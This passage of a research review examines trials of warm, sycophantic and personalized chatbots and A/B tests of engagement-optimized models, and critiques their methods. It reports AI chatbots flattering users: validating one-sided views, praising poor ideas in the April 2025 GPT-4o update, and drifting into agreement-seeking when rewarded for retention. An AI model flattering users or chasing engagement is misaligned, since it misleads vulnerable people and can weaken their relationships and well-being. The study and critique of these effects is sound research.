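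In the calibration study, people could tell λ = 1 from λ = 0.5, and the replies at λ = 1 were still coherent, so indistinguishable or incoherent replies are less likely explanations. The researchers suggest an effect like the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. A chatbot that claims a childhood or professes deep affection after three conversations may seem fake.

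The exact position of the peak is uncertain. With only five doses, a curve with four free parameters can fit almost any pattern, and the data are too sparse to distinguish a peak at 0.4 from one at 0.6. The team had preregistered the comparison of positive with negative doses but added the curve after seeing that the pattern was not a straight line. A separate analysis that treated each dose as its own group still supported the main findings. By the researchers' scoring, the typical model released in 2025 behaved like λ = 0.27, so a further increase in warmth could bring commercial chatbots closer to the dose with the largest effects.

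### Separation distress and the final week

The team measured attachment mainly by agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Average agreement was 6.04 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. People were randomly assigned to the arms and all answered the same question on the same schedule, so this is good evidence that the versions caused the difference.

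The change over time is harder to interpret. Separation distress rose by about 1.92 points per week across the trial, and somewhat faster at higher doses, but Kirk and colleagues attribute the rise to the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

In the first three weeks, "finished this week" meant a weekend without the chatbot, but in the fourth it meant that the conversations were over for good. People could therefore report more sadness at the end without having become more attached since week one. This could also explain why sadness rose more steeply with warm chatbots. For example, if the prospect of a permanent ending raised everyone's sadness by a quarter, people with a cold chatbot would go from 40 to 50 and people with a warm one from 48 to 60. The gap would grow from 8 to 10 points, although neither group's attachment had changed.

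Some of the sadness may also have come from losing a daily routine and a source of income, rather than from losing the chatbot. That would explain why distress rose even among participants whose chatbot was cold and formal. Based on the published slopes, separation distress rose over the month by roughly 4 points with the relationship-avoiding versions and 7 with the relationship-seeking ones.

On the other hand, distress at a permanent loss is part of what psychologists mean by attachment, so a question that brings it out is a reasonable measure. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that, outside experiments, some users of AI companions also grieved when a company changed the companion's personality. A later trial could test whether the announced end causes the distress by telling a random half of the participants that they may keep the chatbot after week four. If distress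 rose equally in both halves, the announced end could not be the reason.

Researchers also disagree about whether sadness at parting is enough to establish attachment. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a review of 12 studies that found no convincing evidence of true attachment to chatbots or robots. In classic attachment theory, a person also wants to stay close to the other, turns to them for comfort and relies on them as a secure base from which to explore. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) takes the opposing view. Its evidence that people use companions for comfort includes experiments in which a companion relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger did. The UK trial measured reliance and feeling understood as well as distress, but relationship-seeking had only a small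 effect on reliance, about a third as large as the effect of the subject of conversation.

### Saying goodbye

Because people may not report their feelings accurately, the researchers also measured behavior. After the last survey, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the chatbot and finishing immediately. Payment was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time but earned no extra money. In the four-week trial, 44% said goodbye, compared with 28% in the single-session trial. Those who said goodbye had reported more separation distress than those who didn't (65.6 points versus 35.9).

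This suggests that the survey answers reflected something real, but the comparison between doses is less clear. Goodbyes were most common at moderately positive doses but also common at the coldest, so the positive and negative doses did not differ significantly on average. Kirk and colleagues suspect that people were curious how such a formal chatbot would handle a farewell. At λ = −1, 15.8% of those who said goodbye felt worse about the chatbot afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% at any other dose.

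Factors other than attachment could also explain the gap between 44% and 28%. People who complete a month of daily sessions may be more conscientious or more interested in AI than people who sign up for a single session. Participants in the single-session trial also had to decide at the end of a long sitting, when many probably wanted to stop.

### The wish for more, and beliefs about consciousness

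At the start and end of the month, participants rated how likely they were to seek AI companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the future. Relationship-seeking chatbots raised this rating by 5.83 points, and emotional conversations raised it by 7.37. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a four-week trial with the same nine-arm layout as the ChatGPT trial, similarly reports that emotional support from AI shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen to receive it.

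The trial recorded whether people intended to seek AI companionship, but nobody checked whether they later did. But Gausen, in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about the AI Security Institute's research, said that people "actually sought more AI companionship" as they enjoyed it less.

Relationship-seeking also changed what people believed about AI in general. At the end of the month, participants with the relationship-seeking versions were 11.01 points more inclined to say that AI assistants seem conscious. They were also 4.93 points more inclined to believe that AI assistants really are conscious and have feelings, although most remained skeptical. This second effect increased linearly with the dose, so the strongest dose was no less persuasive than the moderate one, even though people liked it less. One possible explanation is that a chatbot at λ = 1 talks most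 about its own emotions and experiences, and some people partly believe it.

Kirk and colleagues found no change in these beliefs after a single session and conclude that the beliefs, like the wish for companionship, shift only with repeated contact. But people in the single-session trial answered these questions about a month after their only conversation, whereas those in the four-week trial answered on the day of their last. The single session may have had an effect that wore off. The effects of the longer trial may also wear off, but the researchers did not survey those participants again.

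### No benefit to well-being

The team measured depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social connectedness before and after the month, then combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. Relationship-seeking had no discernible effect on either score. The margins of error make effects larger than about 0.13 standard deviations unlikely, at least for this amount of use.

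People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.09 standard deviations. To test whether the emotional conversations did harm, the researchers compared both groups with the single-session trial. Emotional conversations made no difference relative to a single session, while political ones were associated with an improvement of 0.16. Kirk and colleagues therefore call the emotional conversations a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm. They write in their abstract that extensive use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health, but by this comparison the half who discussed politics did benefit. Both conclusions are uncertain because the people in the two trials had volunteered for very different commitments.

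The researchers suggest that AI companionship may do harm by crowding out healthier activities. *Living with AI Companions* supports this idea with a survey of Character.AI users, in which sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. The UK trial was unlikely to detect such an effect, because five to ten minutes of use per weekday left participants plenty of time for friends. Their social health did not decline.

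### Does liking fall while wanting persists?

Kirk and colleagues interpret these results using a distinction from addiction research between "liking", the pleasure someone takes in an experience, and "wanting", the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes he no longer enjoys. In the researchers' account, people liked the relationship-seeking chatbots less and less, while their separation distress grew and they wished for more AI companionship in future. People also felt less understood as the weeks went by, especially with the warmer versions.

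The data only partly fit this account. Liking for the warm versions fell, but by about 3 points out of 100, and it stayed higher than liking for the cold ones. The evidence that wanting grew comes mainly from separation distress, which rose in the final week for reasons that may have little to do with growing attachment. Sadness at an ending is also an indirect measure of wanting, since people can be sad to finish a good novel without any urge to start it again. Leaving the chatbot available without payment and counting who came back would have been a more direct test.

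The researchers also looked for the pattern in individuals, by estimating whether each person's liking and wanting went up or down over the month.

| | Wanting up | Wanting down |
|---|---|---|
| Liking up | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| Liking down | 23.4% | 19.1% |

More than half of participants came to like their chatbot more. Fewer than a quarter came to like it less but want it more, which the researchers treat as a sign of emerging dependency. This pattern was more common with relationship-seeking chatbots, with one additional case for every 20 people. That implies rates of roughly 26% with those chatbots and 21% with the others. Relationship-seeking chatbots that discussed emotional topics had one additional case for every 12 people, compared with cold chatbots that discussed politics.

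Kirk and colleagues call these figures the "number needed to harm", a term from medicine. Here, "harm" means a combination of two trends in people's ratings, not an illness or a loss of control. The analysis was exploratory, and it counts a slight fall in liking the same as a steep one. The final-week rise in distress also made people in all arms more likely to be counted as "wanting up". That rise alone could explain why the pattern was more common with warm chatbots only if the approaching end affected their users more strongly.

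The best evidence that people kept wanting companionship is their increased wish for future AI companionship, because the researchers measured it before and after the month and compared randomized groups. A month with a warm chatbot left people more open to AI companionship even though the novelty had faded. This result can be explained without assuming that people craved something they had stopped enjoying.

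### How much a few points matter

A six-point difference on a 100-point scale is hard to judge without knowing how much people's answers vary. In a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, sycophancy narrowed the gap between people's inclination to seek advice from AI and from friends and family by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, which is about 6% of the scale's length and a d of 0.19. If answers in the UK trial were similarly spread out, the effect on separation distress would also be small, at about d = 0.19, and the shift from tool to friend would be moderate, at about 0.45.

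An average effect of six points could also come from very different individual reactions. Everyone might have been six points sadder to stop, which would hardly matter, or one person in ten might have been 60 points sadder and the rest unaffected, which would be a serious problem. The researchers looked for especially sensitive groups. Heavy AI users reported 11.4 points more separation distress than people who had rarely or never used AI, almost twice the effect of relationship-seeking itself. Religious participants and people who already liked the idea of a warm chatbot also scored higher on several measures. But these groups scored higher with every kind of chatbot. In 104 tests of whether any group reacted more strongly to the combination of warmth and emotional topics, none was significant after correction. Such tests need far more participants than tests of an average effect, so the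 trial could have missed moderate differences between groups.

Participants spent at most about three and a half hours with the chatbot over the month, on a schedule that the researchers set. Some users of companion apps talk for that long in a day or two, and they choose when to start and stop.

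## Trials of advice: flattering chatbots and chatbots that remember

The steering vector in the UK trial made the chatbot both warmer and more agreeable, so the trial could not show the effect of agreeableness alone. Ibrahim and colleagues randomized sycophancy directly in a three-week trial of 1,364 US adults, who either discussed personal problems with a chatbot or did not use one. In a second trial, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people get relationship advice from a chatbot for five days and varied how much information it had about them.

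### From one conversation to three weeks

Single-session experiments prompted the longer trial. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss with a chatbot a conflict from their own lives. On seven-point scales, people who talked to a sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right than people who talked to a non-sycophantic one, and half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

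An effect like this might disappear as soon as a friend offers a different opinion, but weeks of affirmation might also change what people expect from their friends. In a single-session experiment with 592 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found signs of such a change. After talking to a sycophantic chatbot, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem (d = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about it enough (d = 0.26).

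Two other short experiments suggest why. People said they wanted emotional support and recognition of their strengths far more from those close to them than from AI. Yet the sycophantic chatbot outscored the neutral one most clearly on these kinds of support, while the two scored about the same on practical advice.

### Three ways to answer the same problem

Suppose a user writes that she wants to quit her job because her manager ignores her. The sycophantic chatbot would support her reasoning, perhaps adding that leaving takes courage. The neutral one would give several perspectives on the decision without taking a side, and the challenging one might ask whether she has raised the problem with her manager.

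A single system prompt produced the sycophantic version. The neutral version used a prompt with no instruction about taking sides, plus the second step that removed leftover validation. The challenging version used the same prompt as the neutral one, plus an exchange, hidden from participants, in which a supposed user asks the model to point out contradictions and flaws in reasoning.

The neutral version makes the results easier to interpret. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues compared a reply that affirmed the user's behavior with one that took the majority view on Reddit that the user was in the wrong. A difference between those groups could come from the affirmation, the criticism or both. Comparing sycophantic with neutral replies removes criticism as a possible cause.

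However, few people use a chatbot as neutral as this one. Ordinary models already lean towards affirming users, so making a commercial chatbot neutral would probably have a smaller effect than the difference between the trial's two arms.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the three styles on benchmarks before the study, and then had a language model grade a sample of the conversations. At the end of the trial, participants also rated how much their chatbot had validated and challenged them. All three checks confirmed that the styles differed as intended. However, an analysis of the advice found that the sycophantic chatbot's suggestions were also more self-focused and less considerate of others, so the treatment included somewhat different advice as well as more agreement.

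### What changed after twelve conversations

Participants had four conversations a week, and for each they chose one of 16 topics, such as relationships, career decisions or personal habits. Each conversation lasted 7 to 20 turns. The researchers reset the chat history each time, so the chatbot had no record of earlier conversations.

The table compares the sycophantic arm with the neutral arm.

| Outcome | Primary outcome? | Effect size (d) |
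|---|---|---|
| Inclination to ask the chatbot, relative to close friends and family, for advice | Yes | 0.19 |
| Feeling understood by other people | Yes | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Intellectual humility | Yes | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Rating oneself above the average person | Yes | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | No | −0.20 |
| Time spent with other people | No | −0.03 (not significant) |

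Only one of the four primary outcomes changed. People still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and persisted through all three weeks of use, with little sign that it kept growing.

Ibrahim and colleagues describe participants with the sycophantic chatbot as nearly as likely to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. But the gap between the two was only 0.37 points larger for people with the neutral chatbot. The question was also about the particular chatbot each person had been using. A smaller gap could mean that people had become more willing to ask that chatbot, less willing to ask friends and family, or both.

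Satisfaction was lower in the sycophantic arm (5.51 against 5.70), though people in both arms spent about the same amount of time with others. The researchers therefore conclude that the difference reflects how people felt about their interactions rather than how much they socialized.

One possible reason for the drop in satisfaction is that a sycophantic chatbot turns people against the person they have quarrelled with. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation neither increased blame towards the other person nor reduced perspective-taking. But that drop came after up to twelve conversations. People in the sycophantic arm also reported stronger intentions to act on the chatbot's advice, and since that advice was more self-focused, following it could have harmed some of their relationships.

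People felt slightly more understood by the chatbot as the weeks went by, and this feeling rose faster in the sycophantic arm than in the neutral one. In the UK trial, this feeling fell over time, especially with the warmer versions. People may have tired of the UK chatbot simulating emotions and talking about itself, whereas the sycophantic chatbot mainly agreed with the user. This explanation is only a guess, because the trials also differed in country, topics and underlying model.

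### The comparison with no chatbot

People in the no-AI arm completed only the first and last surveys. Comparing the sycophantic arm with them could show whether three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot leaves people less satisfied with their social lives than three weeks without one. In the main text, however, Ibrahim and colleagues report the drop in satisfaction only relative to the neutral chatbot.

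The meaning of the 0.19-point difference depends on the average satisfaction among people without a chatbot. If that average was 5.7, the neutral chatbot made no difference and the sycophantic one lowered satisfaction. If it was 5.5, the neutral chatbot raised satisfaction and the sycophantic one made no difference. If it was 5.9, both chatbots lowered satisfaction, and the sycophantic one lowered it more.

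The comparison with the neutral chatbot suits a company deciding how agreeable its product should be, but it doesn't show what would happen to someone who confided in a chatbot instead of not using one. Techno Sapiens' *New study*, a newsletter article about the trial, confuses these two questions when it reports that people "in the AI condition" became less satisfied with their human interactions. Only one of the three AI arms was sycophantic, and the published result compares one chatbot with another.

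For emotional well-being, Ibrahim and colleagues do report a comparison with the no-AI arm: people who used any of the chatbots did slightly better than people who used none. The researchers call this result only suggestive. It could also reflect the benefit of regularly setting aside time to think about one's problems, which people in the no-AI arm were not asked to do. The sycophantic chatbot's effect did not differ from that of the other two.

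### Why people choose sycophancy

The researchers had another 500 people describe a personal situation and discuss it for three turns with each of the three chatbots, in random order and without labels. When asked which chatbot they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance.

Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging chatbot more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

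Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that letting users pick a style is unlikely to be enough, and that developers need to reduce sycophancy in the models themselves. The result only partly supports this. If a company with a sycophantic default chatbot offered a menu like this one, about 45% of people would choose something else, which would be a substantial change. The participants also chose after three turns, without knowing what each style was or how weeks of using it might affect them. Early preferences can mislead. In the UK trial, the appeal of the warmer chatbots faded, and OpenAI also found this with an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew in April 2025.

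### How much "feeling understood" explains

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that sycophancy makes people more inclined to ask a chatbot for advice mainly because it makes them feel understood. They support this with a mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a treatment into a part that passes through a mediator and a part that does not:

effect through the mediator = a × b

Here a is how much the treatment changes the mediator, and b is how much the outcome changes with each additional point on the mediator among people in the same arm. In an invented example, sycophancy makes people feel 0.44 points more understood, and each point narrows the gap between AI and friends by 0.5 points. Sycophancy then narrows the gap by 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.22 points through feeling understood.

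The researchers' estimate is also 0.22 points, or 59% of the total 0.37-point shift. The margin of error runs from 0.06 to 0.38, so feeling understood could account for anywhere from about a sixth of the shift to all of it.

They also estimate that 48% of the shift passed through finding the conversations helpful and 34% through being in a better mood. Together with the 59%, these add up to 141% because the three analyses partly count the same effect. Someone who feels understood will often find the conversation helpful and leave it in a better mood. The 59% is therefore not the share left after accounting for helpfulness and mood.

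Random assignment makes a trustworthy, but b comes from comparing people in the same arm who felt more or less understood. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption that nothing unmeasured affects both the feeling and the outcome. If something does, then in the simplest case:

estimated b = true b + (effect of the hidden trait on the outcome × increase in the trait per point of the mediator)

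For example, people who are enthusiastic about technology may feel better understood by a chatbot and also be more willing to ask it for advice. Suppose the true b is 0.2, each point of enthusiasm narrows the gap by 0.6, and enthusiasm is 0.5 points higher for each point of feeling understood. The estimated b is then 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5, as in the example above. But the true effect through feeling understood is only 0.44 × 0.2 = 0.09 points, or 24% of the shift instead of 59%.

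The error can also make b too small, as it would if some people feel understood by almost everyone, including chatbots, and still prefer to go to their friends. Researchers can adjust for traits they have measured, such as earlier trust in AI, but not for traits they did not think to measure. They also have to assume that feeling understood makes people more inclined to ask a chatbot for advice, though people who already like asking one may credit it with more understanding for that reason.

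The same problem affects the explanation for lower social satisfaction. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the drop partly to a narrowing gap between how understood participants felt by other people and by the chatbot, which was 0.56 points in the neutral arm and 0.13 in the sycophantic arm. Feeling understood by the chatbot did not explain the drop by itself, so they infer that human relationships seem less satisfying when a chatbot comes close to matching them.

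The mediation result could also arise without anyone comparing their partner with a chatbot. Someone who argues with her partner will feel less understood by other people, which narrows the gap, and will also be less satisfied with her social life. Across many participants, a narrower gap will then go with lower satisfaction. Sycophancy narrowed the gap mainly by making people feel more understood by the chatbot. A mediation analysis multiplies sycophancy's effect on the gap by the relationship between the gap and satisfaction, so it can indicate a mediated effect where none exists. This would also explain why feeling understood by the chatbot was not a mediator by itself.

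A better test would randomize how much understanding a chatbot shows separately from how often it agrees. For example, two chatbots could agree with users equally often, while only one reflects back what the user seems to feel.

### Five days of relationship advice

Akbulut and colleagues recruited people online and analyzed the 992 who completed all five daily sessions, about 330 in each of three arms. Each session was a typed conversation of 15 to 20 minutes about relationships, on topics such as an old hurt, setting boundaries and planning a difficult conversation.

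In the control arm, the chatbot started every session with no information about the person. In the memory arm, it received a summary of all earlier conversations, updated after each day. In the survey arm, it received a profile of the person's circumstances, personality, values and hobbies, which another model had written from a questionnaire that typically took 26 minutes. Everyone filled in this questionnaire before the trial, so the survey arm differed from the others only in how the researchers used the answers.

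In both personalized arms, the researchers prompted the chatbot to use relevant details subtly, for instance by suggesting a library to someone who likes quiet places without mentioning that preference. People rated these chatbots as clearly more personalized than the control.

Despite this, personalization had little effect on the outcomes that the researchers had preregistered:

- **Closeness:** Participants chose one of seven pictures to show how close they felt to the chatbot. Scores averaged 4.16 in the control arm, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey profile.
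- **Over-reliance:** Participants listed uses for a paperclip while an assistant offered suggestions, some of them physically impossible. People in all three arms accepted similar numbers of impossible suggestions.
- **Self-disclosure:** People in the three arms reported similarly intimate conversations.
- **Regret:** Neither form of personalization made people regret sharing information more.
- **Comfort asking for advice:** People in the personalized arms were no more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice, but the survey arm differed from the control arm in its comfort with human experts.

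These results resemble the UK trial's finding that memory had little effect on a chatbot's appeal. But Akbulut and colleagues designed their trial to detect effects of d = 0.30 or more, so it could easily have missed one as small as the effect of sycophancy on advice-seeking.

In the transcripts, people in all arms revealed more pieces of personal information over time, but the number rose faster in the memory arm. Over the five sessions, it increased by about 0.6 per conversation in the control arm and 1.0 in the memory arm. The questionnaires did not detect this difference, so people may not notice that they are telling a chatbot more. However, this analysis was exploratory, and the difference in the overall averages (3.34 against 3.04) narrowly missed significance after correction.

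### Advice from people and from chatbots

By the end of the five days, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Akbulut and colleagues also report that people in the control and memory arms became less comfortable asking other people, a change they link to the findings on sycophancy. If this decline is real, it would be an important side effect of an ordinary chatbot that was not instructed to flatter.

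The evidence for it is weak, though. Every arm had a chatbot, so the decline could have come from the topics. Participants had spent part of the week thinking about people who drained or had hurt them, which might make anyone more reluctant to confide in others. The question about chatbots also changed, from asking about AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini at the start to asking about the one the participant had been using at the end. Someone could give a higher rating the second time without having changed their mind about chatbots in general.

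The difference between the survey arm and the control arm is better evidence, because everyone discussed the same topics. The researchers suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, so people are less inclined to substitute it for a human adviser. But people in the survey arm felt just as close to their chatbot as the others and rated it equally friendly and kind, which does not fit this explanation well.

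The survey profile's effect on comfort with experts is also smaller than the reported 0.30 points, at about 0.23. The reported figure is the effect on comfort with experts minus the effect on comfort with chatbots, and comfort with chatbots was slightly lower in the survey arm.

### What five days can show

After the first day, people in the survey arm were 0.39 points less willing than people in the control arm to act on the chatbot's advice. Their willingness then rose by 0.05 points more per session than the control arm's, which would close about half of the gap by day five. A one-day experiment could have misled researchers into thinking that personalized advice puts people off, because much of the reluctance seems to have been temporary.

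Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people were uneasy about a chatbot that seemed to know them before they had built any rapport. But willingness was also 0.34 points lower in the memory arm on the first day, when the chatbot had no earlier conversations to use. So the prompt's instructions, or something else about that version, can lower willingness without any personal information. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that the different prompts may be responsible.

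The published prompts support this possibility. Besides the guidance on personalization, the prompts for the memory and survey arms include an instruction to match the user's tone and emotional intensity, which the control prompt lacks. A cleaner design would give the control chatbot the same instructions with an empty profile.

In all three arms, people felt closer to the chatbot each day and rated it as more competent and more useful, trends that a single conversation could not show. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session, or 0.6 points over the trial, far more than any difference between the arms. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure matters more than personalization for these outcomes.

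But the researchers did not randomize exposure the way they randomized personalization. If everyone discussed the topics in the order listed, the first day was about the ideal relationship and the fourth about a time when someone had hurt them. Conversations might then have become more intimate because the topics did. Randomizing the order of topics would separate the effect of exposure from that of the topics. Five days is also too short to show whether closeness keeps rising, levels off or falls once the novelty is gone.

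A chatbot that remembers its users may also flatter them. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes research on sycophancy in long interactions, where a model has a lot of context about its user. A chatbot with a record of someone's opinions can more easily tell her what she wants to hear. Ibrahim and colleagues erased the chatbot's memory after every conversation, and Akbulut and colleagues did not vary sycophancy, so neither trial shows how memory and sycophancy interact. A factorial trial could test this by assigning people to a sycophantic or neutral chatbot, with or without memory, and checking whether memory increases the effect of sycophancy.

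## Product tests and model updates on live users

Companies also randomly assign their own customers to different chatbot configurations. In an A/B test, a random share of users gets a new version of the model, another share keeps the current one, and the company compares what the two groups do. Unlike people who join a research trial knowing that someone is studying them, these users opened the app for their own reasons.

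### How an A/B test works

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes Meta's tests of new models for the AI characters people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A test typically gave the new model to 10% of traffic, kept another 10% on the existing model and lasted a week. Meta judged the result by "breadth", roughly the share of days on which the average user talked to a character, and "depth", the average amount of use among people who used the characters at all. Between July 2024 and April 2025, seven of eight new models increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

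Depth can mislead because a new model may change who counts as a user. Suppose 40 keen users each talk for 40 minutes a week and 20 casual users each talk for 10, an average of 30 minutes. If all the casual users leave because of a new model, the average rises to 40 minutes although nobody is talking for longer. Breadth would fall in this case, so it helps that Meta reported both.

An advantage of A/B tests over recruited trials is that people use the chatbot as they normally would, without a required five minutes a day or an assigned topic. They are also less prone to demand effects, in which participants behave as they think the researchers want. Because the company already has users, it can easily put thousands of them in each arm.

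The main drawback is that usage logs record only what people do, so a company learns little from them about whether someone is lonelier than a month ago. Tests are also often short. A one-week test of the UK trial's warm chatbots would have measured them when they were near their most appealing. Companies also choose which results to publish. OpenAI has described the test of its best-known failed update only in general terms, without figures.

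### Chai's tests of replies selected for engagement

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, March 2023) describes the company's tests in unusual detail. The chatbot was GPT-J, a small open model that the company had trained further on novels. Each time a user wrote something, GPT-J produced four possible replies, and a second model, called a reward model, picked one to show.

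The researchers trained the reward models on users' past behavior. One predicted whether the user would keep talking after a reply. Another predicted whether the user would accept the reply instead of pressing a button to get a different one, and a third predicted both together. They randomly assigned new users to one of these reward models or to none, with at least 10,000 people in each group, and followed them for 30 days. The table shows changes relative to the group without a reward model.

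| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Retention here is the share of users who were active on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. The percentages are relative, so if 10 in 100 users would otherwise have been active that day, a 30.3% increase means about 13 were.

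Of the three versions, the one whose reward model lengthened conversations most did the least to keep people for a month. Chai normally screened new versions by conversation length over about twelve hours, and would have chosen this one on that measure alone. If conversation length predicts retention this poorly, it is unlikely to be a good guide to how people feel.

Irvine and colleagues did not measure loneliness, dependence or well-being. People may have stayed because the chatbot was more fun or because they found it harder to give up, and either would produce the same retention figures. The selection took place outside GPT-J's own weights, so the results do not establish whether the chatbot itself acquired a goal of keeping people.

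*Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a second Chai test, in which a model chosen at random from three small ones wrote each reply. This mixture retained users better than GPT-3.5, which is more than ten times the size of any of the three. Because the replies came from several models, the result applies to the whole configuration and is little evidence about any one model's disposition.

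### A mental health chatbot optimized for return visits

A September 2026 test came closer to measuring well-being. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) tested a way to train Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. They trained a model to predict how users would behave after each reply, including whether they would gain an insight, thank the chatbot, complain or return within a week. They combined 26 such predictions into a score and trained Ash to prefer high-scoring replies.

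The company gave the new version to about 6,700 users for three weeks, under its terms of service, while a similar number kept the old one. The share of people who returned within a week rose by 2.6 percentage points, and total time in conversation did not change significantly. Detecting such a small difference took a large sample. With 327 people per group, as in each mode of the ChatGPT trial, the margin of error would have been about 4.5 times as wide, too wide to distinguish the difference from chance.

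The researchers also had language models label what users wrote. Users of the new version expressed positive emotions in 11.9% of exchanges, compared with 10.0% for the old one, while signs of general distress stayed about the same. The researchers did not use a symptom questionnaire, because surveys burden users and many people drop out.

Unchanged distress in people's messages is weak evidence that their actual distress is unchanged, as the team's simulations illustrate. Before the live test, Zhu and colleagues tried different scores on simulated users. Rewarding Ash only when users agreed with it produced 95% of the predicted retention gain from the full score. The easiest way to get someone to agree is to tell them what they already think, and the researchers treat this result as a form of sycophancy. The simulated users also expressed less distress, but they wrote shorter messages, and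 the researchers conclude that they were opening up less rather than feeling better.

Nobody has tested the agreement-only version on real users because the team considered such versions too risky for vulnerable people. The simulations are only a rough guide. Across 43 comparisons from earlier live tests, they correctly predicted the direction of the change in retention 65% of the time, and 86% of the time when both the simulated and the real change were statistically significant.

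### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a GPT-4o update to everyone after users liked it in an A/B test, but the update made the model more sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Although each change had looked beneficial by itself, the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

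OpenAI's standard evaluations and the A/B test both favored releasing the update, which the small group of users in the test seemed to like. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports a result that the company's account leaves out. According to four employees, people who had this version, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily. The rate of return had by then become an important measure for the product team.

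Some expert testers who had talked to the model at length told OpenAI that its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which they say found HH too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. The company had no sycophancy test among its release checks, so the testers had only their impressions to set against favorable numbers, and OpenAI based its decision on the numbers.

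The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. Users soon complained about absurd flattery, and one who asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" was told that the idea had potential. OpenAI found that the model's replies also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It changed the system prompt on Sunday night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI based the withdrawal on two days of user feedback and internal monitoring, and no trial had measured how the update affected people's well-being.

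Because the A/B test assigned users at random, HH probably did bring more people back each day, but the test cannot show whether they came back for better help or for more praise. The complaints do not contradict this result, since people who complain publicly are not a random sample of users.

An A/B test also compares a new version only with the current one. If each update is slightly more agreeable than the last and wins its test, sycophancy can build up without any single test showing a large change. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. The company withdrew HH and went back to its March version, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept the March version because it did not want to lose gains in math, science and coding.

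OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over behavior problems even when A/B results look good. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it did not measure success by time spent but did pay attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly. It treats returning as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. That is often true, but people who had become dependent on ChatGPT would also return.

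### Updates that reach everyone at once

Companies sometimes change chatbots without keeping a comparison group. In February 2023, the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less flattering and felt colder to many users.

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied both events using 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products. Boles reports that they compared the 30 days before each update with the 30 days after. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Many users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become someone else. Among posts expressing such loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health. According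 to Infobae's *Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots emocionales pueden tener impacto* (2026), a language model classified the posts and two of the researchers checked 350 by hand. Negative posts about Replika were elevated on 29 of the 30 days after the update.

Without a control group, a before-and-after study has to assume that nothing else changed:

observed change = effect on users + change that would have happened anyway + change in who posts

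The last term is a particular problem on a forum. Suppose a forum has 100 posts a day, 13 of them negative. After an update, the usual members post as before, but 40 more people each post a complaint every day. Now 53 of 140 posts are negative, or 38%, the same share as on the Replika forum. The update would have caused those complaints, but the rise from 13% to 38% would greatly exaggerate how many users were upset. Forum members also read one another's posts, so a few angry posts can make others more negative.

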